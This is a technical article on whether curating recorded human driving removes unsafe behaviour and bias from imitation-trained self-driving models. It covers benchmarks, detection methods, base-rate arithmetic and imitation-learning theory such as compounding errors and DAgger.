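# Curating training data to remove unsafe behaviour and bias from driving models: methods and limits

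## How driving models learn from recorded driving, and what curation changes

Many recent self-driving systems use a neural network trained to imitate a recorded driver, usually a person, by producing the path the driver took in each situation. This network, called a driving model, turns sensor data or a description of the scene into a planned path or control commands. The recordings contain a great deal of uneventful driving, but also people rolling through stop signs, following too closely and speeding. Developers curate the recordings before training by choosing which stretches to keep, how much weight to give each one and whether to alter any. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls for shifting attention from the quantity of data to its value. For safety, the open question is whether curation removes rare dangerous behaviour or only makes common faults less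 frequent.

NVIDIA, which sells chips and software for automated vehicles, writes in the product brief for Halos, its safety system for such vehicles, that it runs "AI-powered curation workflows" to "filter out undesirable behaviors and biases before training" so that its models learn safe behaviour (NVIDIA, 2025). The brief does not list these behaviours, give a rule for recognising them or include a figure for the amount of data removed. Two months earlier, in the March 2025 post that launched Halos, NVIDIA had described the same filtering as one use of the system's programming interfaces, rather than as a step in its own training. The fact that a tool can filter data does not show that the resulting models drive better.

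The company's more technical documents add little. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* describes a "data factory" in which engineers use early models to choose which recordings people label next, then retrain and repeat. It also states that more diverse and unbiased data make the networks safer, but gives no figure. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), the model card for a large driving model, lists about 115,000 hours of driving video. It does not mention removing bad driving or compare a filtered version with an unfiltered one. That training corpus is private, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), so outsiders cannot check what is in it. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, discusses curation at some length, but uses the term for choosing recordings to test a finished system.

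None of these customer-facing documents gives a measured effect of the filtering, though a talk or research paper may. Good evidence would compare two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, counting specific faults when both drive the same test routes. A good record on the road would not show that the filtering worked, because other safeguards could prevent a crash whatever the model had learned. In a 2026 post on robotaxis, NVIDIA stresses fixed, rule-based safety functions, such as automatic emergency braking, that run alongside the learned model.

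### What a model learns at a stop sign

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce a driver's recorded actions. Researchers call the driver the expert, even if the driving is poor. As a car approaches a stop sign, for example, it logs its camera images, its speed and position, and the path it follows over the next few seconds. This recording is a demonstration. *RAP* (2025), a method that trains planners partly on simplified renderings of recorded scenes, uses seven-second clips, with the first two seconds as input and the path over the other five as the prediction target.

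Training adjusts the network until its paths lie close to the recorded ones. In a simple form it minimises the loss

L = (1/N) Σ wᵢ · ‖f(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

where N is the number of demonstrations, xᵢ is the input from demonstration i, yᵢ is the path the driver took, f(xᵢ) is the path the model predicts, and wᵢ is a weight, normally 1.

Suppose the driver rolled over the line at 2 metres per second, about 7 km/h. A model that predicts a proper two-second stop ends up at least 4 metres behind the recorded car, and the loss counts that gap as error, while a model that predicts the roll has almost none. The formula has no term for the stop sign, the law or a child on the kerb, and it penalises a metre of error equally on an empty road and at a crowded crossing.

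Now suppose that in ten approaches that look alike, seven drivers stop and three roll through at 2 metres per second. With squared error the best single prediction is the average, so at the moment when the seven stand still the model's car moves at 0.6 metres per second. It slows down a lot and never stops, which is what none of the ten drivers did. Models that output several candidate paths, or a probability distribution over paths, can avoid the averaging. They tend to reproduce both habits instead, in something like the recorded proportions. In either case the share of rolled stops in the data affects what the car does, and curation works by changing that share. (Why a smaller share need not mean safer driving is a question for theory.)

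Older, modular systems use separate components to detect objects, predict their movement and plan a path, while an end-to-end model does all of this in one network. *DriveSuprim* (2025) writes this as T = Planner(Img, Lidar), where Img is camera images, Lidar is laser-scanner data, and T is a sequence of future positions or control actions. An engineer can write "stop at stop signs" into a modular system's planner, but an end-to-end model has no obvious place for that rule, which is much of the reason its training data matter so much. Marco Pavone, NVIDIA's lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, said in the NVIDIA launch post that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification".

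Few current models learn from imitation alone, though. Some choose from a fixed list of possible paths, and *DriveSuprim* explains that the scores they train on can include safety and traffic rules as well as closeness to the human path. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses one such model, Hydra-MDP, with a list of 16,384 paths. NVIDIA trains its Alpamayo models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well on a chosen measure. In models like these, a penalty for breaking rules may outweigh a bad demonstration, and it is harder to tell how much of an improvement came from the data.

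### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path, and software measures how far it lies from the path the driver took. The proposed path does not affect the recording, so if it drifts half a metre towards the kerb, the next image still comes from the middle of the lane and the model never has to recover. In a closed-loop test, the model controls the vehicle, usually in simulation, so the drift changes the next image and other road users may react to it.

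Open-loop tests can make a successful filter look like a loss of accuracy, because they compare the model's driving with what the recorded driver did. If some drivers in the test recordings rolled through stop signs, a model that has learned to stop scores worse on those clips. A closed-loop test can instead count how often the car crosses the line without stopping.

Open-loop tests are still useful for some claims. Topan and colleagues recommend plain replay for finding false alarms in automatic braking, because an unwarranted trigger is itself evidence and replay is orders of magnitude cheaper. They want a closed-loop test with realistic sensor data for collisions during turns across traffic. Dimlioglu and colleagues cite earlier findings that the usual open-loop measures correlate poorly with closed-loop driving quality.

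NVIDIA publishes open-loop and closed-loop results for three Alpamayo models. The open-loop figure is the average distance over 6.4 seconds between the driver's path and the closest of six paths the model proposes, so the other five could be far worse without affecting it. The closed-loop figure is a score from AlpaSim, a simulator described below.

| Model | Open-loop distance (lower is better) | Closed-loop AlpaSim score (higher is better) |
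|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 Nano | 1.22 m | 0.73 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 Nano | 0.916 m | 1.37 ± 0.10 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 0.911 m | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

Both measures rank the models in the same order. The distance falls by a quarter between the first two models, while the closed-loop score nearly doubles. The distance barely changes between the last two, and the small gain in closed-loop score may not be real, given the stated uncertainty.

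### The test beds

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with artificial towns, traffic and weather. Researchers often use it to collect demonstrations from an automated expert with access to the simulator's internal state, so they know exactly what the expert did and can deliberately introduce faults into its driving. CARLA's images do not look like those from a real camera, which limits how well results apply to real driving.

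Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark that runs in CARLA. It tests driving on short routes, each with one kind of difficult encounter, such as another car cutting in, so a failure points to a particular skill.

nuPlan is a collection of recorded driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, with a benchmark for planners. *RAP* puts it at over 1,200 hours of annotated logs, of which only about 120 hours include camera data. Planners on nuPlan typically receive a map and the positions of other road users instead of images, and the benchmark has both open-loop and closed-loop modes.

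NAVSIM uses recordings from the same source but gives the model real sensor data. It sits between the two kinds of test. The model plans once, and a simple simulation follows the plan for a few seconds without producing new images. Its extended score combines nine measures, which cover collisions, staying on the road, driving direction, traffic lights, progress, time to collision, lane keeping and two kinds of comfort. None covers stop signs, so the score doesn't penalise a model for rolling through them.

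AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source closed-loop simulator, renders 3D scenes reconstructed from recorded clips. NVIDIA has released more than 1,500 of these scenes, each about 20 seconds long. The model can take a different path from the recorded one, and the images still stay close to real camera footage. How close they stay needs to be checked. Topan and colleagues do this by rerunning a real drive in simulation with the same software and treating any divergence as a measure of the simulator's error.

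### What developers try to correct

NVIDIA's phrase "undesirable behaviors and biases" could cover several different faults in a dataset, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The most obvious flaw in recorded driving is unsafe or illegal driving by the expert, such as a rolling stop. The fault is in a particular clip, so a person or a program can in principle identify it, though audits of driving datasets show that this is hard in practice.

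A dataset as a whole can have an unbalanced mix of situations even if every clip shows faultless driving, for example when it has too many motorway miles and too few school crossings. Dimlioglu and colleagues find that clips of curvy suburban roads in Pittsburgh and clips of dense traffic in Las Vegas improve different parts of the NAVSIM score at different rates. Their method adds clips from whichever group is expected to raise the total score most. Because it does not look for bad driving, its success does not show whether curation can remove bad driving. It is also not obvious which clips a model needs. *PAD* (2026) argues that rarity, coverage and difficulty describe the clip itself and do not establish how training on it will affect the model.

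A shortcut is a cue that predicts the expert's action in the data without being the reason for it. Cars often reach a stop sign behind another car, so a model may learn to brake when the brake lights ahead come on. It may also learn to keep braking when its own speed has been falling for the last second. Both cues work well on the recordings but fail when the car arrives alone and a little too fast. The demonstrations are all correct, so a filter for bad driving would remove none of them.

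A driving system can meet its overall target for failure rates while its failures fall heavily on particular groups of people, which Topan and colleagues call "risk transfer". In an example they borrow from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, a system is safer than human drivers overall, but most of its accidents involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. The cause may be that the training data contains too few examples of such people or labels them poorly.

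The Halos documents do not define "biases". The *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* describes building up a matrix of locations, conditions and scenarios, which suggests that NVIDIA means biases in the mix of situations. Promising to remove those would be much narrower than promising equal safety for all pedestrians.

### How developers change the data

Before training, a developer can change the weights w, the recorded paths y and the inputs x in the loss formula above.

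Filtering deletes demonstrations that a rule, a classifier or a person marks as undesirable, which is equivalent to giving them zero weight. *RAP* follows NAVSIM in filtering out two kinds of clip: those so simple that driving straight at constant speed scores well, and those in which the human driver scores badly. The filter deletes the second kind whether the low score comes from bad driving or a faulty annotation. *RAP* also trains on the paths of other vehicles in the recordings, but its filter for those vehicles doesn't check driving quality, because the data lack the route information needed to compute the score.

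In selection, developers pick the clips they want. *AXE* (2026) describes an entry in a 2026 competition on AlpaSim. Over four rounds, the team picked 1,400 clips from a labelled set of about 10,000, guided partly by gaps in coverage and partly by known failures.

Reweighting changes how much some demonstrations count but deletes none. In the example with ten drivers, a filter that catches two of the three rolled stops leaves one bad demonstration in eight. Keeping all ten demonstrations but counting each of the seven proper stops three times also gives bad driving one-eighth of the total weight. The two methods therefore have the same effect on the averaging model, whose car still creeps over the line, at 0.25 metres per second instead of 0.6.

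Relabelling keeps the recorded scene and replaces the driver's action with a better one. If the driver rolled through a stop, for example, the developer keeps the images of the approach and replaces the recorded path with one that ends at the stop line. This preserves an example of that junction, which filtering would remove. But someone has to decide what the better path is, and a poor choice teaches the model a new fault.

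Scene reconstruction builds a 3D model of a recorded scene so that software can render it again with different paths or traffic. Topan and colleagues describe creating test data by changing the car's approach speed, shifting the timing of crossing traffic and adding a vehicle that blocks the view. Developers can create training data the same way. *RAP*, which uses simplified renderings, similarly shifts the car's own path in a randomly chosen 10 per cent of logs to train the model to recover from errors. No driver drove the shifted path, so the developers have to supply the correct one themselves.

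## Audits of driving datasets: what they contain and how bad driving is detected

Developers have to find a clip of bad driving before they can delete, down-weight or relabel it. Watching the 115,000 hours of video behind NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super would take nearly 60 people a working year, so developers have good reason to let programs make the first pass. Some programs do little more than divide a distance by a speed, while others use a large model that answers questions about video. All of them miss some bad driving and wrongly flag some good driving.

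### Near misses

Crashes are too rare in recorded driving to separate good drivers from bad ones, so traffic engineers also count near misses, using what they call surrogate safety measures. The best known is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. For one car following another it is

TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂), when v₁ > v₂

where d is the gap between the cars, v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ is the speed of the car in front. A car doing 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind one doing 10, has a time to collision of 4 seconds.

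To judge a clip, a program takes the position and speed of everyone in the scene from human or automatic labels. It calculates the time to collision at each moment and flags the clip if it ever falls below a threshold. In the NAVSIM benchmark, introduced in *NAVSIM* (2024), a path fails if the time to collision drops below the threshold at any step in four seconds.

Time to collision is undefined for a car that tailgates at 30 metres per second, 6 metres behind another car at the same speed, because the gap is not closing. Time headway, d / v₁, does detect the tailgating, because its value is only 0.2 seconds. Neither measure detects a car that rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction. Both also require a tracked object, which Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *WOD-E2E* is a problem with something as shapeless as a flock of birds. A low value also does not show who was at fault.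 When a child runs into the road, the time to collision drops even if the driver reacts perfectly.

### Traffic rules as formulas

A program can check for a rolled stop if someone writes the rule in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A stop-sign rule might require that the car not cross the line until its speed has fallen below 0.1 metres per second. In symbols this is ¬cross U (v < 0.1), where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The program evaluates the formula on the logged speeds and positions and returns true or false.

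Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities, also gives a margin, the amount by which the driver kept or broke the rule. For the rule "always stay within the speed limit", the margin is the smallest value of the limit minus the car's speed during the clip. A car that peaks at 17 metres per second where the limit is 15 has a margin of −2 metres per second. Developers can use margins to delete clips with serious breaches and keep those with trivial ones.

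Turning the law into formulas is harder. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) wrote German rules for dual carriageways as formulas and found gaps in the regulations' definitions. The paper tested the formulas on real traffic and reported that people broke the rules to varying extents. It left checking for false alarms and missed violations to later work, so some of the reported violations may result from faults in the formulas.

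German law requires a gap large enough to stop in if the car ahead brakes suddenly, but gives no number. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules* (2022), Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues used a gap of three seconds, which is recommended practice in the United States. They measured compliance with this gap and with posted speed limits in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 103,354 segments of 20 seconds from six American cities, and sampled it once a second. They considered the German motion datasets too small and too uniform for the purpose. The distance score is the actual gap divided by the distance the car covers in three seconds, and the speed score is the speed limit divided by the car's speed. Both scores are capped at 1, which means full compliance.

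| Rule | Data points | Full compliance | Average score | Vehicles left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-second gap | 14.3 million | over 50% | 0.867 | below 5 km/h |
| Speed limit | 4.4 million | over 60% | 0.967 | below 80% of the limit |

Each data point is one driver's average over one scenario. Nearly half of the drivers broke the three-second rule at some point, but most broke it only mildly. Almost 80 per cent scored at least 0.75, which corresponds to a steady gap of 2.25 seconds. Many of the violations would not have counted under a two-second rule.

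The speeding figures need a similar correction. Excluding slow cars also excludes cars that were obeying the limit, so the share of speeders in all traffic must be lower than in the table. Almost all of the scores were above 0.75, which the paper describes as driving no more than 25 per cent over the limit. Under the paper's formula, however, a score of 0.75 means driving a third over the limit.

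The lowest distance scores should indicate the most dangerous driving, but the count is least reliable there. Scores below 0.4 were rare, though their number rose slightly again close to zero. Bogdoll and colleagues investigated the increase and found errors in the dataset, mostly overlapping vehicle detections. A filter that deleted the worst-scoring clips would therefore start by removing many in which nobody had driven badly.

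The audit also covers all the traffic in the scene. Each segment has about 139 data points, so almost all of them describe cars other than the one recording. A model that imitates only the recording car doesn't copy these other drivers' habits directly, but *RAP* could, because it also trains on the paths of surrounding vehicles.

### What human driving scores

Composite scores combine several checks into one number. The original PDM score in NAVSIM, named after a planner called the Predictive Driver Model, is simpler than the extended score described earlier:

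PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

Every term runs from 0 to 1. NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. TTC is the pass-or-fail check above, and C measures comfort by checking whether acceleration and how quickly it changes stay within set limits. EP measures progress as the distance the car covers along its route divided by the distance that a rule-based planner estimates it could safely cover. To score a recorded driver, the software runs the driver's path through the simulation as if a model had proposed it.

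On NAVSIM's standard test set of about 12,000 scenes, recorded drivers score 94.8 out of 100. They get full marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress. Progress therefore accounts for almost all of the 5.2 points they lose.

Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, found the same pattern in about 103,000 scenes. Of the 45,413 recorded paths that scored below 95, all but 160 lost weighted points only on progress. The researchers also generated alternatives by smoothly bending and stretching each recorded path, and in 61.3 per cent of scenes at least one alternative scored higher than the driver. In most cases the driver had probably just gone more slowly than the planner calculated was possible. A driver who slows down for a ball in the road loses points if the ball isn't labelled. Like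 the extended score, this score ignores stop signs, so stopping fully at one earns no points and may lower the progress score.

nuPlan's closed-loop score weights progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort 5:5:4:2, according to *CaRL* (2025). It multiplies the result by penalties for faults such as collisions and driving in the wrong direction. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) replayed the recorded drivers' paths in 1,118 scenarios. The paths scored 94 when the surrounding traffic was also replayed, but 80 when simulated cars reacted to their surroundings.

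The replayed car drives the same path in both runs, but in the second the other cars are no longer where they were when the driver chose that path, and the replayed car cannot adjust. A developer who used the reactive score to find bad clips would therefore delete some because of conflicts that never happened. The size of the drop also varies between publications. *PlanAgent* (2024) reports a score of 75.86 for what appears to be the same reactive test.

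In Dauner and colleagues' experiment, a rule-based planner scored 92 on the reactive test, 12 points more than the human drivers. The nuPlan paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), warns that planners that merely avoid collisions and stay on the road may outscore those that try to drive like a human, and calls for finer measures that depend on the situation.

### NAVSIM's filter

Human drivers score well on NAVSIM, but its scenes have already been through the filter that *RAP* also uses. NAVSIM is built from OpenScene, a compact version of nuPlan with camera data. Recorded drivers average 91 out of 100 on the unfiltered scenes, and a car that holds its speed and heading averages 79, because so much of the driving is easy. The filter drops a scene if holding speed and heading scores above 80 or if the human driver scores below 80. After filtering, holding speed and heading averages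 22 and the human driver about 95. About 103,000 samples remain for training and 12,000 for testing.

The second threshold, 0.8, removes every scene in which the driver causes a collision, leaves the road or fails on time to collision. Under the formula, failing on time to collision alone limits the score to 7/12, or 0.58. The filter therefore guarantees the perfect safety marks on the test set, so those marks are not evidence of how rarely people drive dangerously. It also removes some drivers with no safety fault, because a driver who covers less than 52 per cent of the planner's distance scores below 0.8 even with full marks for everything else.

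*NAVSIM* uses this threshold to ensure that each scene has an acceptable solution and to remove faulty annotations, such as misplaced boxes around vehicles. The threshold was not designed to remove bad human driving, and the paper doesn't report how many of the deleted scenes contained bad driving and how many contained faulty annotations.

### Vision-language models

Near-miss measures and composite scores depend on labelled positions, and most also need a map. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so it can work from video alone. A developer could give it frames from an approach to a junction and ask whether the car stopped before the line. Narrow questions probably work best. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) used such a model to identify the important objects in driving scenes, and the labels were much better when the model answered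 yes-or-no questions than when it wrote open-ended descriptions.

Their main use of the model shows how the wording of a prompt can hide bad driving. They gave it a few frames and the path the car went on to take, called this the expert's path, and asked it to explain why the car had followed it. The resulting 240,500 captions matched the recorded paths better than captions written without that information. But if a car had rolled through a stop sign, the model was being asked to justify this as expert driving, and nobody checked the captions afterwards.

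NVIDIA's published curation steps for Cosmos, its family of video-generating models, also include a vision-language filter, which Jin and Luo's *Data Curation* describes only as "high-precision semantic validation". The other filters look for poor lighting, blur, watermarks, too much or too little movement, and footage from games or animations. Jin and Luo report that about 4 per cent of clips survive the whole process, which leaves roughly 200 million. None of the listed filters checks whether a driver obeyed the law or kept a safe distance, so deleting the other 96 per cent could leave the share of bad driving unchanged.

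### Human raters

Waymo, which operates robotaxis, used both software and human reviewers to build WOD-E2E, a dataset of 4,021 segments showing rare situations. In a case study of 6.39 million miles of driving, rules and a language model picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent. Reviewers kept 30 per cent of those miles, and by their standard the rest were false alarms. The dataset's figure of less than 0.03 per cent for how often such situations occur comes from this result. The case study doesn't measure how many rare situations the search missed. The search also looked for rare situations rather than bad driving, and the recorded car may have handled an animal on the road or a cyclist losing control well. Sometimes a person was driving the car and sometimes an automated system was.

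Raters then scored possible responses to these situations. They first found the moment when a decision became necessary. A prediction model generated up to 64 paths from that moment, and software reduced these to a varied set of usually fewer than 12. The raters picked three, including at least one they considered appropriate. Each path started with 10 points. The raters took off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They could take off more when a path had several faults.

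Human raters can recognise hazards that have no label and accept that leaving the road was the right decision. But the rating scale is coarse, since a path with a single safety fault still gets 8 out of 10 under the standard deductions. The raters also saw what the other road users did next, which the driver could not have known.

The three rated paths came from the prediction model, and Xu and colleagues do not report how often raters preferred one of them to the path the car had taken. The closest published figure is from Rowe and colleagues, who report that the recorded paths have an average rater feedback score of 8.13 on the validation set, on a scale from 4 to 10. A path that stays close to a rated one receives that path's points, and the score falls steeply with distance.

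An average of 8.13 could mean that the recorded car often chose a worse response, that the best of the three paths often had a fault itself, or that the car took a good path that none of the three resembled. The rolled stop and the two-second stop described earlier could also get the same score. They can end up only about 4 metres apart, and for a car that starts at 11 metres per second or more, "close" after five seconds means within 7.2 metres along the road.

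### What the datasets mostly contain

Besides bad driving, an audit can look for a lack of variety. In nuScenes, a widely used dataset designed for object recognition, about 75 per cent of scenarios involve simple straight driving, according to earlier work cited in *NAVSIM*. On nuScenes, a model that ignores the cameras and extrapolates from the car's own motion can match the best open-loop results.

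nuPlan has 70 scenario types. Dauner and colleagues took up to 4,000 examples of each for training and ended up with about 177,000, where a full set would have had 280,000. At least a third of the types must therefore have had fewer than 4,000 examples, even in the largest annotated public driving dataset.

Even in WOD-E2E, most of the driving is straight ahead, although this includes emergency braking and swerving. Turns make up about 30 per cent, lane changes 10.3 per cent and motorway entries 1.7 per cent.

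Correcting one imbalance in a dataset can create another. NAVSIM's filter mostly removes scenes in which the car is stationary or moving fast in a straight line. This raises the share of turns but leaves fewer examples of high-speed driving, where mistakes do more damage.

The datasets also cover few places. Waymo's motion data come from six American cities, and nuPlan's come from three American cities and Singapore. WOD-E2E does not name its cities, but three of them supply most of the segments. An experiment with CoVLA, a Japanese dataset of 10,000 half-minute videos, gives some idea of how much this matters. Rowe and colleagues trained one model only on CoVLA, where cars drive on the left, and it scored 7.74 on Waymo's rare situations, compared with 7.95 for a model trained only on Waymo's data. The difference is small, but the Japanese training set was also more than seven times as long,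 and the score allows fairly large errors.

Weather is harder to assess. WOD-E2E includes scenes in snow, but Xu and colleagues break the dataset down by city, situation and manoeuvre, and give no proportions for rain, snow or darkness. (How well datasets represent different groups of people is a matter for fairness tests.)

### What a good detector leaves behind

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 clips, of which 1,000 show dangerous driving. A detector catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

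| | Dangerous clips | Safe clips |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Deleted | 900 | 19,980 |
| Left for training | 100 | 979,020 |

Deleting the flagged clips reduces the share of dangerous clips from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,800. Yet only 4 per cent of the deleted clips were dangerous, because safe clips are so much more common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. People could review the 20,880 flagged clips and restore the safe ones, but they would still miss the 100 dangerous clips that the detector didn't flag.

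Those 100 are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose that the detector relies on time to collision and that 100 of the original 1,000 clips show cars running stop signs at empty junctions. It could catch all the others and miss every one of these. Overall, dangerous driving would fall by 90 per cent, while this particular fault would remain exactly as common as before. A single detection rate can hide this, so an audit needs a separate rate for each kind of fault. (Whether a lower share of bad clips changes how the trained model drives is a question for experiments.)

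False alarms are probably more common among clips in which the driver handled a difficult situation well, for example by braking in time for a child. Suppose that 10,000 of the safe clips are of this kind. If the detector flags 30 per cent of them and 1.7 per cent of the other safe clips, its overall false-alarm rate is still about 2 per cent, but the developer loses 3,000 of the best examples of how to respond to danger.

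Filters meant to remove bad driving probably also remove some reasonable responses to emergencies. Time to collision drops in an emergency whatever the driver does. Xu and colleagues object that the PDM score heavily penalises leaving the road, even when doing so is a reasonable way to avoid a crash, and that it gives weight to comfort when a driver may need to brake or swerve hard. NAVSIM's filter would delete a scene in which the driver avoided a collision by driving onto the verge.

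*PlanAgent* reports that recorded drivers average 94.03 on nuPlan's ordinary test scenarios and 85.96 on a set of hard ones, with the surrounding traffic following its recorded paths in both. A fixed cut-off for bad driving would therefore probably flag a larger share of the hard scenarios. The averages don't show whether people drove worse in those scenarios or the score penalised good emergency driving. To find out, reviewers would have to check a sample of flagged and unflagged clips from both sets and count the false alarms in each.

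## Theory: why deleting bad examples may leave bad behaviour

Even if an audit found nearly every clip of bad driving, deleting those clips might not produce a model that drives well. Imitation learning theory gives four reasons, each based on assumptions that real driving models only partly meet.

### Imitation favours common behaviour

Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, made the simplest of these arguments at an event in October 2024. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, its chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Shwartz, describe end-to-end training as maximising P(y|x), the probability of the path y that a human driver would take given the preceding video x. They argue that this objective favours "common & incorrect" driving over "rare & correct" driving. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without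 stopping completely, so a model that imitates them well will do the same. Their slides apply the same reasoning to rude drivers who cut in line and to reckless drivers.

The slides give no figure for how often drivers roll through stop signs. Suppose that in 1,000 recorded approaches, 950 drivers roll through and 50 stop fully. If a filter deletes a share c of the rolled stops and no full stops, 950(1 − c) rolled stops remain. Full stops outnumber them only if c is above 1 − 50/950, or 94.7 per cent.

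| Rolled stops caught | Rolled stops left | Full stops left | Share of remaining examples that roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 66% |
| 94.7% | about 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 16% |
| 99.9% | about 1 | 50 | 2% |

If the filter catches 99 per cent of the rolling stops, what the trained model does depends on how it chooses a path. A model that always outputs the more probable kind of stop would stop properly every time, but it would still roll if the filter had caught only 90 per cent. A model that samples paths in proportion to their probability would roll through about one stop sign in six. A model that averages the drivers' speeds would cross the line at 0.3 metres per second if the rolling drivers all crossed at 2 metres per second.

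The overall share of rolled stops can mislead, because P(y|x) depends on the model's input, x. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 approaches had crossing traffic and 40 of those drivers stopped fully, while only 10 of the 900 drivers at empty junctions did. After a filter removes 99 per cent of the rolled stops, they make up about 1.5 per cent of the remaining examples with crossing traffic and 47 per cent of those at empty junctions.

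The most probable path can belong to a less common kind of behaviour. If the 950 rolling drivers cross the line at speeds spread evenly between 1 and 4 metres per second, each 0.1 metre-per-second band contains only about 32 of them, fewer than the 50 drivers at a standstill. A model that picks the single most probable speed would stop, even though 95 per cent of drivers roll.

Relabelling also does much better than deletion here. If the developer replaces the path in every rolled stop that the detector catches, all 1,000 examples remain and only 9.5 of them still show a rolled stop. That is about 1 per cent, compared with 16 per cent after deletion.

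The argument also assumes that the model learns only by imitation. According to the slides, imitation doesn't separate correct from incorrect, so developers of language models add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people judge to be better. Many driving models, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo series, are also trained with more than imitation, so the argument is a stronger objection to pure imitation than to end-to-end models in general.

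The slides make a second point, about "glue code", the hand-written rules that engineers put around learned components. In a separate post, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz note that Tesla's end-to-end system had been described as working without any. They reply in the slides that curation has only moved the glue code offline, since someone still has to decide that a rolling stop is wrong and write that into the filter. (Tesla's handling of stop signs belongs with the record of deployed vehicles.)

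This seems right, but it isn't obviously a defect. An offline program can look at the whole clip, including what happened after the car reached the line, and people can check its output. The same slides list "the future is known" as a reason Mobileye's own automatic labelling works better offline. But the developer loses the check in the vehicle, which would apply at every stop sign. A rule in the filter affects only the training examples, so the trained model may still roll through. Mobileye keeps such rules in the car and presents its design as a rival to Tesla's, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

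### Errors compound

A model that imitates a perfect driver still makes small mistakes of its own, and these can take it into situations that the driver never got into. Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on the resulting damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where π is the model, π* is the expert and J is the total cost of a drive consisting of T decisions, each of which costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the model acts differently from the expert in a situation taken from the expert's own driving.

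The square arises because the model has about T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε. After that mistake, it may be in a situation that none of its examples cover, so it may also get every remaining decision wrong, up to T of them.

A model that makes ten decisions a second makes 100 in ten seconds, so T is 100. If it errs once in a thousand decisions and its mistakes don't affect later decisions, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1. If they do, the bound allows up to 10. Over 20 seconds, the first figure doubles to 0.2 and the second quadruples to 40. The number of mistakes can't exceed the number of decisions, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of H and εH², where H is the number of decisions.

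A bound gives only a maximum, but Ross and colleagues cite a problem, due to Kääriäinen, in which errors do grow this way. A model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it relies on its own last prediction. With the same error rate and 100 items, the formula for that problem gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, 47 times as many as if one mistake did not lead to others.

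Two experiments with video games show the same weakness. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart by imitating a human player. More laps from the player did not reduce falls from the track, because most laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a near-optimal planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so its demonstrations contained almost nothing that a filter for bad play would delete. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, but the imitator sometimes ended up right against one and got stuck. Again, more demonstrations did not help.

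Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The developer first trains a model on the expert's demonstrations and then lets the model drive. The expert labels each situation the model got into with the action it would have taken there. The developer adds these labels to the dataset, retrains on all of it and repeats the process. In the racing game, each round added one lap, about 1,000 examples, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. This is relabelling, except that the scenes come from the model's driving instead of the expert's.

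Under certain conditions, DAgger replaces the squared term in the bound with roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the trained models themselves get into, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A car half a metre out of position is easy to correct, so u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. If a mistake can't be corrected, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T. This is why *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* can prove that in the worst case DAgger does no better than ordinary imitation, even with an expert available to answer questions. Researchers are still refining these results, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) derives guarantees for a version of DAgger that uses a logarithmic loss.

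Curation can remove examples of recovery because they often look like bad driving. Suppose a clip shows a driver drifting towards a parked car for two seconds and then steering back over the next three. The time to collision drops below the filter's threshold, so the filter deletes the clip. That removes two seconds of bad driving, but also three seconds showing what to do when the car is too close. The model may drift less often, but its own prediction errors will still make it drift sometimes, and it will have fewer examples of how to get back.

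*Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) describes an obstacle-avoiding vehicle whose imitation model had not learned to recover, so its errors could grow. The researchers used DAgger to collect extra examples from unsafe situations and near-collisions, the kind that a near-miss filter would remove.

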